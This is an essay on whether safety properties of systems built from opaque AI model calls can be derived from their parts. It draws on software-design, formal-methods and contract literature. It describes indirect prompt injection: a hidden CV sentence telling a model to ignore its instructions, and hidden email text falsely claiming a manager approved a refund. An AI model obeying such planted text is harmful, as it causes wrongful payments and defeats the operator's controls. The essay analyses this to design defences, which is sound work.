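# Black-box encapsulation and the limits of composing safety guarantees from opaque AI components

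## The black-box principle and chains of model calls

The black-box principle is a rule of software design that programmers should be able to use a component knowing only its published interface and a description of what it does, not its inner logic. Programmers have followed the rule for half a century, first inside single programs and later between companies that sell each other services over a network. For example, an online shop that takes card payments usually has code that sends an amount to a payment company and gets back an approval, and nobody at the shop has read the payment company's code.

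Companies now use AI models in the same way. A model call is a request to a model and the answer it returns. A program forms a chain when it passes that answer to another model call or to code that acts on it. The models in a chain are often opaque components, meaning that the system's builder sees their inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. Somebody still has to judge whether the whole chain is safe, for instance whether it could send money to the wrong people or leak a customer's data. Under the black-box principle, that person works only from what can be observed outside each component. Whether this is enough to support a claim about the whole chain depends on the principle's original assumptions.

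### Information hiding

The usual starting point is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which examines how to divide a program into modules, the pieces that different people write separately. Its test case is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

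Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The first version followed the flowchart, with one module each for input, shifting, sorting and output, plus one to run the others in turn. These modules worked on shared tables in memory, so each depended on the tables' layout. In the second version, each module hid one design decision from the others. A line-storage module, for example, would return the third character of the second word of line five on request, and no other module depended on how the characters were stored in memory. Parnas called this criterion information hiding.

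The second version was easier to change. If the programmer stops packing characters four to a machine word, every module in the first version needs rewriting, but only line storage does in the second. Parnas also expected the second version to be easier to understand, because a reader could study one module at a time. A safety claim built from parts relies on this expectation.

But a module could not hide everything. Parnas's companion paper, *A technique for software module specification with examples* (1972), required a module's specification to be "sufficiently precise and complete" that others could write software against it with no further information, and to contain nothing more. Parnas applied the second requirement strictly. The shifting module in the indexing program specified an order of shifts that its callers did not need, and he called this a design error because it ruled out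 implementations that would have worked equally well.

Parnas's modules were also work assignments within one project. Whoever was responsible for the whole program had access to the code behind each interface, so if a module's specification turned out to be wrong, someone could read the code.

### Services that belong to someone else

Service-oriented architecture, a style of building business software that spread in the 2000s, carried the idea across company boundaries. One company offers a capability, such as a credit check, and other companies' programs call it. *Service-Oriented Architecture*, from the industry standards consortium The Open Group, lists four properties of a service: it represents a repeatable business activity with a specified outcome, it is self-contained, it may consist of other services, and it is a "black box" to its consumers. InfoQ's *The Open Group SOA Source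 Book* (2009) shows that the consortium's 2009 handbook already used the same wording.

The most careful account of what the box hides is in an older OASIS standard, *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture 1.0* (MacKenzie, Laskey and colleagues, 2006). It defines a service as opaque, meaning that its implementation is typically hidden from consumers. The exceptions are the information and behavior exposed through the interface and whatever consumers require to determine whether the service meets their needs. The Open Group compared the definitions of several standards bodies in *Navigating the SOA Open Standards Landscape Around Architecture* and found that they agree on both the opacity and the need for a description that lets consumers judge suitability.

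The second exception, the description of what the service does and under what conditions, matters more for safety. The interface only specifies how a consumer phrases a request, so any argument that a larger system will behave safely has to use the description as a premise.

MacKenzie and colleagues call a provider's internal actions "private and fundamentally unknowable", meaning that outsiders cannot see them and should not have explicit knowledge of them. In their example of an airline booking, the passenger and the airline share one fact, that a seat is reserved, and how the airline keeps its records does not concern the passenger.

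They also concede that nobody can describe every effect of using a service, and that any description rests on unstated assumptions its readers must already share. They think a description can still be adequate if it has enough scope and precision for the intended use. Household electricity shows how little that can be. The consumer has to know the plug, the voltage and the load limit, while the utility assumes that the consumer will connect only compatible devices. This works because the facts that matter for safe use fit on a label and rarely change.

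The standard calls agreements of this sort contracts in an informal sense, meaning measurable assertions about what the parties require and expect of each other. A contract in the formal sense pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. The standard also requires a policy to be enforceable, and MacKenzie and colleagues call a constraint that nobody can enforce "a wish" instead.

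### Agents as black boxes

Software agents, programs in which an AI model chooses the next step, have adopted the black-box principle almost unchanged. The clearest example is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for passing tasks between agents from different makers. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), the company announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and the first stable version was released in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that more than 150 organizations support it.

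"Opaque Execution" is a guiding principle in an early version (0.2.1) of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Agents are meant to work together using their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, and none has to reveal its "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The stable version is based on the same assumption. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) explains that a client does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client gets a card describing the agent, a task identifier, and the states the task passes through.

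The motive for hiding a component's internals has shifted since 1972. Parnas hid design decisions so that they would be easy to change, which helped everyone who worked on the program. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* credits opacity with protecting data privacy and intellectual property. These are respectable motives, but they mostly favor the component's owner and give the owner no reason to open it when a customer wants evidence.

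The customer therefore has only the Agent Card to rely on, a small file that holds the agent's name, address, version, login requirements and skills. The card is A2A's answer to the second OASIS exception, but it gives little detail. Under Google's specification, a skill's description serves as "a hint to understand what the skill does", and the provider chooses the format of the version number. No field holds an error rate or the conditions under which the skill works. Ghumare finds the examples that accompany a skill "closer to product copy than to documentation", since other agents read them when they decide where to send work.

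By contrast, the protocol specifies the form of messages exactly. An agent whose card does not offer push notifications must answer a request for one with a specific error, and in version 1.0 a server that sends a status update before announcing the task also triggers an error. Providers can now also sign their cards cryptographically, which establishes who published a card but not whether the route planner it lists plans good routes. A developer can therefore verify much of how two agents communicate, but very little about whether either agent's output is correct.

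### How a model call differs from a conventional service

The gap matters more because the missing description of a model call generally does not exist, even in the provider's private records. Parnas could say what the line-storage module should return for every possible request, and a bank can state that a withdrawal must not exceed the balance. But suppose a user asks for a fair refund proposal from a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it receives. The provider can specify the form of the exchange, such as how long the request may be and what it costs. Nobody has written down the correct answer for each request, not even the provider's engineers, because they trained the model on examples instead of programming it with rules.

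The answers also vary. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers at different times. A weather service's answers also change from day to day, but the consumer can learn from the service's description what those changes reflect.

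A third difference is that a model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on through the same channel, as one stretch of text. Schneier (2024) points out in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the telephone network once had a similar problem. It carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. The phone companies solved this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

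Nobody has managed the equivalent for language models, which leaves them open to prompt injection, where a model treats text in its input data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's system.

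The title of the piece refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which passes the user's text to the database in a slot that the database can never interpret as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between an order and a quotation. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data as data, or by training the model to give priority to its instructions. But David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and advises against using a model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

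Finally, the provider can replace the model without changing its address. Information hiding was meant to allow this, and for Parnas it was harmless because the specification fixed what had to stay the same. Without a complete specification, a new model can satisfy the interface fully and still answer differently, and the consumer may get no warning.

These problems may not be new to services. MacKenzie and colleagues explicitly allow a service to do its work through manual processes, so there may always have been a clerk behind the interface, and clerks are inconsistent, follow no complete specification, and leave for other jobs. Some of the ways firms cope with fallible staff, such as second signatures and spending limits, may therefore carry over to models. But a clerk who reads "your manager has already approved this" in a customer's letter knows that the customer wrote it, while a model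 has no equally dependable way to tell the customer's words from the manager's.

### A refund system

Consider an invented online shop that handles refund claims with four model calls, all to outside providers, and a piece of ordinary code.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | The customer's email | A form with the facts of the claim |
| Assessor | The form and the customer's record | A proposed amount |
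| Reviewer | The form and the proposed amount | Approval or refusal |
| Writer | The outcome | A reply to the customer |
| Payment code | The approved amount | A payment |

The shop wrote the payment code and can read every line of it, but the four models are opaque components. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, Reader extracts the order number and the complaint. Assessor then looks up what the customer paid and proposes a refund, Reviewer approves it, the code transfers the money, and Writer tells the customer that the refund has been made.

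Now suppose the email also contains a line of white text on a white background, addressed to any software that reads it, stating that a manager has already agreed to a full refund. Reader may copy this statement into the form as a fact about the claim. Assessor receives only the form, which comes from another part of the shop's own system, so the stranger's statement now looks like the shop's information. Each call has accepted valid input and returned output in the proper format, so a check of the interfaces alone would find nothing wrong.

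The shop sets four requirements for the system:

- **R1.** It makes no payment above 500 euros without a person's approval.
- **R2.** Nothing from another customer's record reaches the reply.
- **R3.** At most 1 claim in 500 leads to a wrong payment.
- **R4.** It treats equal claims alike.

In R1, "person" means a member of the shop's staff, so Reviewer's approval does not count. R2 allows Writer to mention the customer's own order. In R3, a payment is wrong if it goes to somebody who is owed nothing or if the amount is wrong. The rate is a share of all claims, so at most 20 out of 10,000 claims may end in a wrong payment. Two claims are equal under R4 if they match on everything that the shop's refund rules take into account. The rules do not take into account the customer's name, command of the language or luck, so a system that pays one customer in full and another only half on identical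 facts breaks R4, even if the only cause is the random draw of tokens.

All four requirements limit harm, but none of them ensures good service. A system that rejected every claim with the same polite sentence would meet all four, so the shop has to judge usefulness separately.

An engineer or auditor checking whether the refund system meets R1 to R4 can read the payment code and the instructions the shop sends to each model. They can also record every input and output, and run as many trial claims as the budget allows. Their only other information about the models is what the providers choose to publish.

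## Which kinds of safety property can be derived from the parts

Before sending thousands of trial claims through the refund system, the auditor should work out on paper what it takes to derive each of the four requirements from facts about the components. The requirements differ in this respect, and measurement does not change that. A simple test is to ask what evidence would prove that the system had broken a requirement. For R1, the record of one claim is enough if it shows a payment of 800 euros and no approval from staff. For R4, the auditor needs two records, because a refund of 40 euros is unequal only by comparison with another. R3 needs a count over many claims. R2 also needs a comparison, although one reply seems to be enough.

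### Properties of a single run

Computer scientists call the record of one run a trace. In the refund system, a run is the handling of one claim, and its trace lists, in order, the email, the form, the proposed amount, Reviewer's answer, any approval by staff, the payment and the reply. The system can be modeled as the set S of all traces it could produce. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces. The system has the property if S ⊆ P, meaning that every trace it could produce is permitted. Whether a trace is permitted does not depend on the other traces in S.

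Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divided trace properties into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. They proved that any trace property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property, so that a trace satisfies the original exactly when it satisfies both. For example, a correct program never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and does finish (liveness).

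R1 is a safety property. Once the code has transferred 800 euros without approval, a later approval does not undo the violation. "Every claim eventually gets a reply", which the shop did not require, is a liveness property. No finite record can prove a violation of it, because a customer who has waited a year might still get a reply. Adding a 14-day deadline makes it a safety property, because a claim still unanswered on day 15 proves a violation.

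"Safety" in this technical sense differs from the absence of harm. Alpern and Schneider count first-come-first-served service as a safety property, though jumping a queue may hurt nobody. Harm can also come from inaction, as with a smoke alarm that never sounds. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. (Deadlines are an exception if the clock keeps running.) The shop's system could therefore meet its requirements by refusing everyone.

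Recent work on AI agents has the same limit. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents an architecture in which a supervising component checks every change of state against a list of global rules. The paper leaves liveness to a follow-up, so it guarantees that the agents do nothing the rules forbid, but not that they finish the job.

### Why these properties compose

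A property composes if the whole system provably has it whenever each component has it or meets its contract. Trace properties are well suited to composition because every run of the whole system contains a run of each component. If Assessor never proposes more than the customer paid, that remains true whatever it is connected to. The auditor can therefore check whether everything known about the components' individual runs logically implies the requirement.

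A component usually guarantees something only on an assumption about its surroundings, which include the other components, so the reasoning can become circular. Abadi and Lamport give an example with two components, each receiving the other's output. One guarantees never to send a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and the other guarantees never to send a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. It follows that neither number is ever sent. This argument is valid even though it looks circular, because one component would have to send its forbidden number first, before receiving the other's, and its guarantee rules that out.

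If "never" is replaced with "eventually", one component guarantees that it will eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the other guarantees that it will eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. Two components that wait for each other forever meet both guarantees without sending anything. The main condition of Abadi and Lamport's general theorem is therefore that the assumptions are safety properties, although the guarantees may include liveness. The resulting proof rule is the basis for reasoning with contracts.

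R1 can be derived without assuming anything about what the four models return. Suppose the payment code refuses to transfer more than 500 euros unless a member of staff has entered an approval. Then R1 holds in every run, provided that money can leave the shop only through this code and that no model can enter an approval in a staff member's name.

### Properties that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term "hyperproperty" to cover requirements that cannot be checked one run at a time. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, or traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system S satisfies H if S ∈ H. Any trace property can be restated as a hyperproperty, but many hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property.

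R4 is one of the more manageable hyperproperties because two finished claims that are equal under the refund rules but led to different payments are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if any violation can be proved with at most k finite traces, so R4 is 2-safety. They proved that a system has a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, run side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property. For R4, that property is that two copies of the refund system, given equal claims, never make different payments. An auditor can use the same idea in paired trials, though trials cover only some of the possible pairs and the theorem is about all of them.

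R4 does hold for a whole chain if every step respects it. Equal claims have to produce equal forms, equal forms have to produce equal amounts (when the records also match in every respect the rules depend on), and so on down to the payment. But a model that draws its tokens at random can propose two different amounts for the same form, so for most language models the auditor can't rely on this condition to derive R4 for the chain.

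It is harder to see that R2 is a comparison. Searching each reply for other customers' names and addresses would catch only crude leaks. Suppose Writer ends each reply with one of three polite phrases, chosen at random, and a new version picks the phrase according to whether the previous customer's claim was refused. Every reply is still one that the old version could have sent, and none contains anybody else's data, but a reader who knows the pattern learns something about the previous customer. To find this leak, the auditor has to hold one customer's claim fixed, change the previous customer's record, and see whether the replies change.

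Clarkson and Schneider give a smaller example of this. One system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen nondeterministically, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, but only the second reveals the secret. Computer scientists call this kind of narrowing refinement. It cannot break a trace property, because removing runs cannot add a forbidden one, and it cannot break R4, because removing runs cannot add a conflicting pair. But it can break confidentiality, so a new model that a provider describes as a more predictable version of the old one could leak information that the old one kept secret.

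When components answer at random, even checking the set of possible replies can miss a leak, because the leak may change only how often each reply occurs. Clarkson and Schneider therefore also define a probabilistic version of confidentiality, which requires every observable outcome to be equally likely from any two starting situations that look the same to an observer.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why such properties can fail when components that each have them are connected. Many definitions of confidentiality require that certain alternative runs be possible, so that an observer cannot tell which one took place. Connecting two components removes runs, because the output of one has to fit the input of the other, and the removed runs may include the alternatives that confidentiality requires. McLean found that the confidentiality properties he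 studied generally hold when components run side by side or in series, but not generally when there is feedback, where a component's output influences its own later input through another component.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents. It uses k-safety hyperproperties to argue that authorizing each of an agent's actions separately does not authorize its behavior as a whole.

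### Rates over many runs

McLean gives average response time, an example he takes from Abadi and Lamport, as a useful property that does not belong to single traces. Their method can express the requirement that the average stay below one millisecond within any single run of at least 10,000 requests. It cannot express a limit on the average over all responses in all possible runs, because whether one slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

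R3 is a requirement of this sort, since a single wrong payment does not break it. In Clarkson and Schneider's scheme, an average over all runs is formally a hyperproperty too, but R3 is better treated separately from R2 and R4 because the auditor has to know how often things happen, including how often each type of claim arrives, which two well-chosen runs cannot show.

The shop could turn R3 into a trace property by treating its whole trading history as one run and requiring at most 20 wrong payments in every block of 10,000 claims. This would be a safety property, since the twenty-first wrong payment in a block is an identifiable bad event. It would help the bookkeeper but do little for the derivation. Because the model answers at random, any block could exceed the limit, so a provider can still only claim a probability of staying within it.

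The components' individual error rates also don't determine the error rate of the whole system. If Reviewer misses errors on exactly the claims Assessor gets wrong, all of Assessor's errors lead to payments, but if Reviewer fails only on other claims, it stops all of Assessor's errors. The two models could have the same individual error rates in both cases, so the auditor also needs the joint failure rate, which is how often both models fail on the same claim.

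The table gives the result for each requirement, along with the liveness property for comparison.

| Property | Class | Does it compose? | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1: no payment above 500 euros without a person's approval | Trace property (safety) | Yes | The components' guarantees together imply it, and their assumptions hold |
| Every claim eventually gets a reply (not required by the shop) | Trace property (liveness) | Sometimes | No circle of components that wait for one another |
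| R2: nothing from another customer's record reaches the reply | Hyperproperty | Not in general | Depends on the exact definition of confidentiality and on the wiring, with feedback the main danger |
| R3: at most 1 claim in 500 leads to a wrong payment | Rate over runs | Not from the components' rates alone | The joint failure rate and the mix of claims are known |
| R4: equal claims get equal treatment | Hyperproperty (2-safety) | Yes, along a chain | Every step gives equal outputs for equal inputs |

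### The objection that only whole systems are safe

Many safety engineers would distrust deriving a system's safety from its parts. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, observes that engineers successfully predict the behavior of systems from their components "most of the time". That is good enough for a laptop, which can occasionally freeze, but safety has to hold all the time. When it fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction between components. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, and not the components inside them. His slides for the same talk add that component failures are seldom disclosed, whereas someone examining a specific aircraft can ask what hazard each component poses there.

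Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, goes further and argues that accidents can happen without any component failing. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed even though its landing legs and software both met their requirements. The legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, as expected. The software engineers had been given a specification in which such signals meant that the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines during the descent.

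Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without reference to the plant it operates in. She calls safety emergent, meaning that it exists only in the whole system and depends on how the parts interact.

Leveson's lander example is strong evidence against inferring safety from reliable components, but much weaker evidence against deriving a precisely stated property from precisely stated guarantees. She states the constraint that the lander violated, which is that the descent engines must stay on until the craft reaches the surface. This is a safety property of a single run in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Anyone deriving it from the parts would have needed the premise that the legs send their signal only on touchdown. The known behavior of the legs contradicted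 that premise, so the derivation would have failed at the point where the design was wrong.

Leveson is still right that somebody has to look at the whole system to find the constraint. The shop could not learn from the descriptions of the four models that it needs R1 to R4. It has to identify these requirements by thinking about customers, money and staff, and if it chooses the wrong ones, even a perfect derivation of them would not protect anyone.

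Designers can also reduce the number of interactions that anyone has to consider. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety record of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and flights into phases, with tightly controlled handovers between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

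### Unforeseen pathways and unforeseen behavior

In 2011, Rushby considered it infeasible to guarantee critical properties by composition alone, but thought the reasons deserved study. He traced unexpected interactions to unanticipated pathways between components and to unanticipated behavior along known pathways.

Engineers can block unforeseen pathways by partitioning. In modern aircraft, many functions share the same computers and networks, and partitioning protects each function as if it had its own computer and network, so that a faulty autopilot cannot write into the memory of the flight management system. Partitioning also means that when engineers add a component, what they have established about the existing ones still holds. By itself, though, partitioning is enough only for properties that forbid a flow of information.

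The refund system could have an unforeseen pathway if Writer's provider kept notes from earlier calls and used them in later ones. One customer's details could then reach another by a route that is not in the shop's diagram. The white text in the customer's email is a different problem because it travels through connections the shop built on purpose, from the email to Reader, into the form and on to Assessor. The shop cannot remove those connections without ending the service.

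To handle unforeseen behavior on known pathways, Rushby suggests monitors that limit what passes between components, and proofs that the intended interactions are correct. Such proofs depend on finding the assumptions they require, and he shows how to search for them in a standard aircraft design, the self-checking pair. Two identical processors do the same calculation, and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. Rushby used a program to search an abstract model of the design for any case in which a wrong result gets through without an alarm. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled the case out, and repeated the search until no cases remained.

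He ended up with four assumptions. Two can fail only if two faults coincide, which he considered improbable. The third concerned processors that receive different inputs but happen to compute the same result, and he could eliminate it by having each processor also send its input to the checker. The fourth, which he thought needed further attention, was that when both processors receive the same input, that input is correct.

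Although Assessor and Reviewer are not identical processors, both depend on the assumption that Reader's form is accurate. If Reader has copied a false statement about a manager's approval into the form, the two models can agree on a full refund without either making an error of its own.

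## Writing a contract for a component that cannot be inspected

A contract writes down a dependence such as the one Assessor and Reviewer have on Reader's form. Its assumption and guarantee refer only to what passes through the interface, so an auditor can write a contract for a model that nobody outside the provider has inspected. Making the contracts of several components compatible is harder.

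### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In the standard method Rushby describes, engineers show that component A guarantees p if its surroundings provide q, and that component B guarantees q if its surroundings provide p. When they connect A and B, each becomes the other's surroundings, and "under various technical conditions" the pair guarantees both p and q.

Without a loop, the technical conditions are no trouble. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the statement that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. Their basic rule is:

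⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here "true" means that nothing is assumed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. For example, let P be the property that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. The shop's payment code satisfies P assuming the approved amount never exceeds the price. If Assessor never proposes more than the price, and Reviewer can only approve or refuse, that assumption holds and so does P.

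Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose the shop's first contract says that Assessor proposes only justified amounts, provided that Reviewer refuses every unjustified one. The second says that Reviewer refuses every unjustified amount, provided that Assessor proposes only justified ones. Assessor then proposes 200 euros for a 40-euro kettle, and Reviewer approves it. Each model's contract assumed something false about the other model, so neither contract required anything. Both models therefore kept their contracts, even though the customer received 160 euros more than the kettle's price.

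The statements "p if q" and "q if p" are both true when p and q are both false, so they don't establish either one. Making each guarantee depend only on what has already happened solves this. Suppose A maintains p through step n + 1 whenever q has held through step n, B does the same with p and q exchanged, and neither assumes anything about the first step. Then p and q both hold at step 1. If they hold through step n, each component's assumption has been true so far, so they also hold through step n + 1. By induction, neither ever fails. The same reasoning applies to Abadi and Lamport's two components that never send a 1 or a 2. It fails for the kettle because Assessor's guarantee depends on a verdict that comes later. It also works only for safety properties, since "eventually sends a reply" does not fail at any particular step.

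*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the circular form for groups of learning agents. Each agent may rely on all the others' obligations while meeting its own, with no fixed order among them, and the obligations are written in a logic that can express only safety properties. The shop can avoid the circular form because its chain runs in one direction. Reviewer's contract can make assumptions about Assessor's proposal, as long as Assessor's contract makes none about Reviewer's verdict.

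### Contracts as sets of behaviors

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, take their formal definition from *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste and colleagues, 2018). A contract is a triple C = (V, A, G), in which V is a set of variables, and the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviors over those variables. A component with the set of behaviors M satisfies the contract if

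M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

so that every behavior either keeps the guarantee or takes place in surroundings that have broken the assumption.

This definition makes it easy to write a worthless contract. A component satisfies its contract in every run where the assumption fails, however badly it behaves. If Reader's contract assumes that emails contain no deceptive text, it places no requirements on how Reader handles the deceptive emails the shop worries about. The formal checks that Xiao and colleagues apply to a contract catch only extreme cases, because they test only whether any surroundings could satisfy the assumption and whether any component could satisfy the contract.

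The choice of V also limits what a contract can require. Reviewer receives the form and the proposed amount but not the customer's record, so its contract cannot require it to compare the amount with the price paid. If the shop wants that comparison, it has to give Reviewer the record or do the comparison elsewhere.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) defines an algebra for working with several contracts. Contract C₁ can replace C₂ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, or in set terms, if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. When two components run together, they guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂, and their environment has to satisfy only the parts of their assumptions that they don't satisfy for each other.

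The most useful operation for opaque components is the quotient. It takes the contract C₁ of a whole system and the contract C₂ of one known part, and gives the least demanding contract that the missing part must meet:

C₁ / C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

The missing part may assume whatever the whole system may assume, plus what the known part guarantees. It must ensure the system's guarantee and everything the known part assumes. For R1, the known part is the payment code, so the rest of the system only has to ensure that money can leave the shop only through that code and that only staff can enter approvals, which are the code's two assumptions.

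### Components built in ignorance of each other

The algebra works once the contracts exist, but Rushby doubts that separately written contracts will fit together. If components A and B are meant for general use, their makers presumably knew nothing about each other, and it takes "good fortune or unusual prescience" for the assumptions of one to match the guarantees of the other. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case, since the provider may sell the same model to people who translate novels and people who process refunds.

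The refund system already has a mismatch of this sort. Reader's contract could guarantee that every statement in the form appears in the customer's email, and a program could check this if Reader quoted its sources. But Assessor has to assume that the form presents the customer's statements as claims and contains no decisions that only staff can make. The hidden line about a manager's approval does appear in the email, so Reader meets its guarantee while Assessor's assumption fails. The shop would notice the mismatch only by comparing the two contracts.

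ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part, such as a microcontroller, before any manufacturer has chosen it for a car. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the conditions of use and the safety requirements it assumes, and develops the chip to meet those requirements under those conditions. The manufacturer must later confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the chip or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

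Under this procedure the supplier can develop a component without knowing which car it will go into, but must publish its assumptions in enough detail for a stranger to check them. A2A's Agent Card has no field for such assumptions. They would also be harder to write for a model than for a chip. A chip's supplier can specify conditions such as voltage and temperature, while a model's provider would have to describe the kinds of text on which the model can be trusted.

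### Computing the weakest assumption

An engineer can sometimes calculate a component's weakest assumption instead of guessing what the component needs. This is the least demanding condition on its surroundings under which it still delivers its guarantee. The guarantee holds in any surroundings that satisfy the condition and can fail in any that violate it.

Rushby approximated this calculation by hand when he searched for the assumptions behind the self-checking pair, in which a checker compares the results of two processors. His model used a third, ideal processor as the standard of correctness and left the function f that the processors compute unspecified. Engineers who analyze an abstract design often substitute a simple function, such as f(x) = x + 1, but that would have hidden the assumption about different inputs that give the same result, because x + 1 is different for every x. The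 shop would make the same mistake if it tested its code with a stand-in for Assessor that always proposes the full price.

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the calculation for a system that contains a neural network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) had already proposed assume-guarantee proofs for such systems. Their example is an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the center line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller steers by these estimates. The plane must never be more than 8 meters from the center line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

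The researchers separated the controller and the plane's motion, which they could model exactly, from the camera and the network. First they confirmed that the system is safe if the network is always right. Then they let the network's estimates take any value and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. The remaining sequences made up the weakest assumption. They never had to analyze the network, so the result applies to any network installed in its place.

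The assumptions were small. In the coarsest version, the controller and the plane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. In the finest, the controller and the plane had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumptions were also more lenient than requiring every estimate to be correct. In one situation, with the plane well to one side and turned sharply, three of the nine possible estimates keep it safe, and two of those are wrong.

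However, the plane cannot compare the estimates with its true position, because it relies on the network to find that position. An assumption that a monitor can enforce during operation must therefore refer only to the estimates. This makes it stricter, because it must rule out every sequence of estimates that would be dangerous in at least one possible position. In simulations based on 11,108 images, the probability that the network would violate this stricter assumption approached 1 as the run got longer, so a monitor that enforces it keeps the plane safe but will eventually have to intervene. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids assuming the worst case by replacing the network with probabilities estimated from recorded sensor readings, so its conclusions can be no more reliable than those recordings.

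The same leniency would apply to the refund system. Reader can get the color of the kettle wrong without harming anyone, so the form needs to be accurate only where an error would change the payment. But the shop could not take the calculation as far. Păsăreanu and colleagues could work backwards because they had an exact model of everything except the camera and the network. The shop can work backwards from a wrong payment only through its own payment code, which gives the requirement that the approved amount be correct. The next components back are Reviewer and Assessor, and nobody has an exact model of either.

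### Contracts for language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, still lists assume-guarantee contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs vary from run to run. Several 2026 proposals address this problem in different ways.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, attaches probabilities to the contract. It consists of preconditions, invariants (conditions on the agent's state), governance rules (limits on its actions) and recovery procedures. The author of a contract marks each invariant and governance rule as hard or soft. A single violation of a hard clause, such as a spending limit, is a breach, while an agent may violate a soft clause, such as a professional tone, if it recovers quickly. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of a given length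 if, provided the preconditions hold at the start:

- with probability at least p, it never violates a hard clause, and
- with probability at least p, whenever it is violating more than a share δ of the soft clauses, it is back to δ or less within k steps.

Bhardwaj's δ is a tolerated share of broken clauses, although *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a level of confidence, which is how statisticians often use the symbol.

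Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 independent steps, it stays fully compliant with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a recovery procedure repairs 95% of violations in time, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The second figure counts repaired violations as successes, so an agent can reach it while breaking clauses regularly. That is acceptable when the agent can, for example, rewrite a rude sentence before anyone reads it, but recovery does not help with hard clauses, such as one that forbids payments to strangers.

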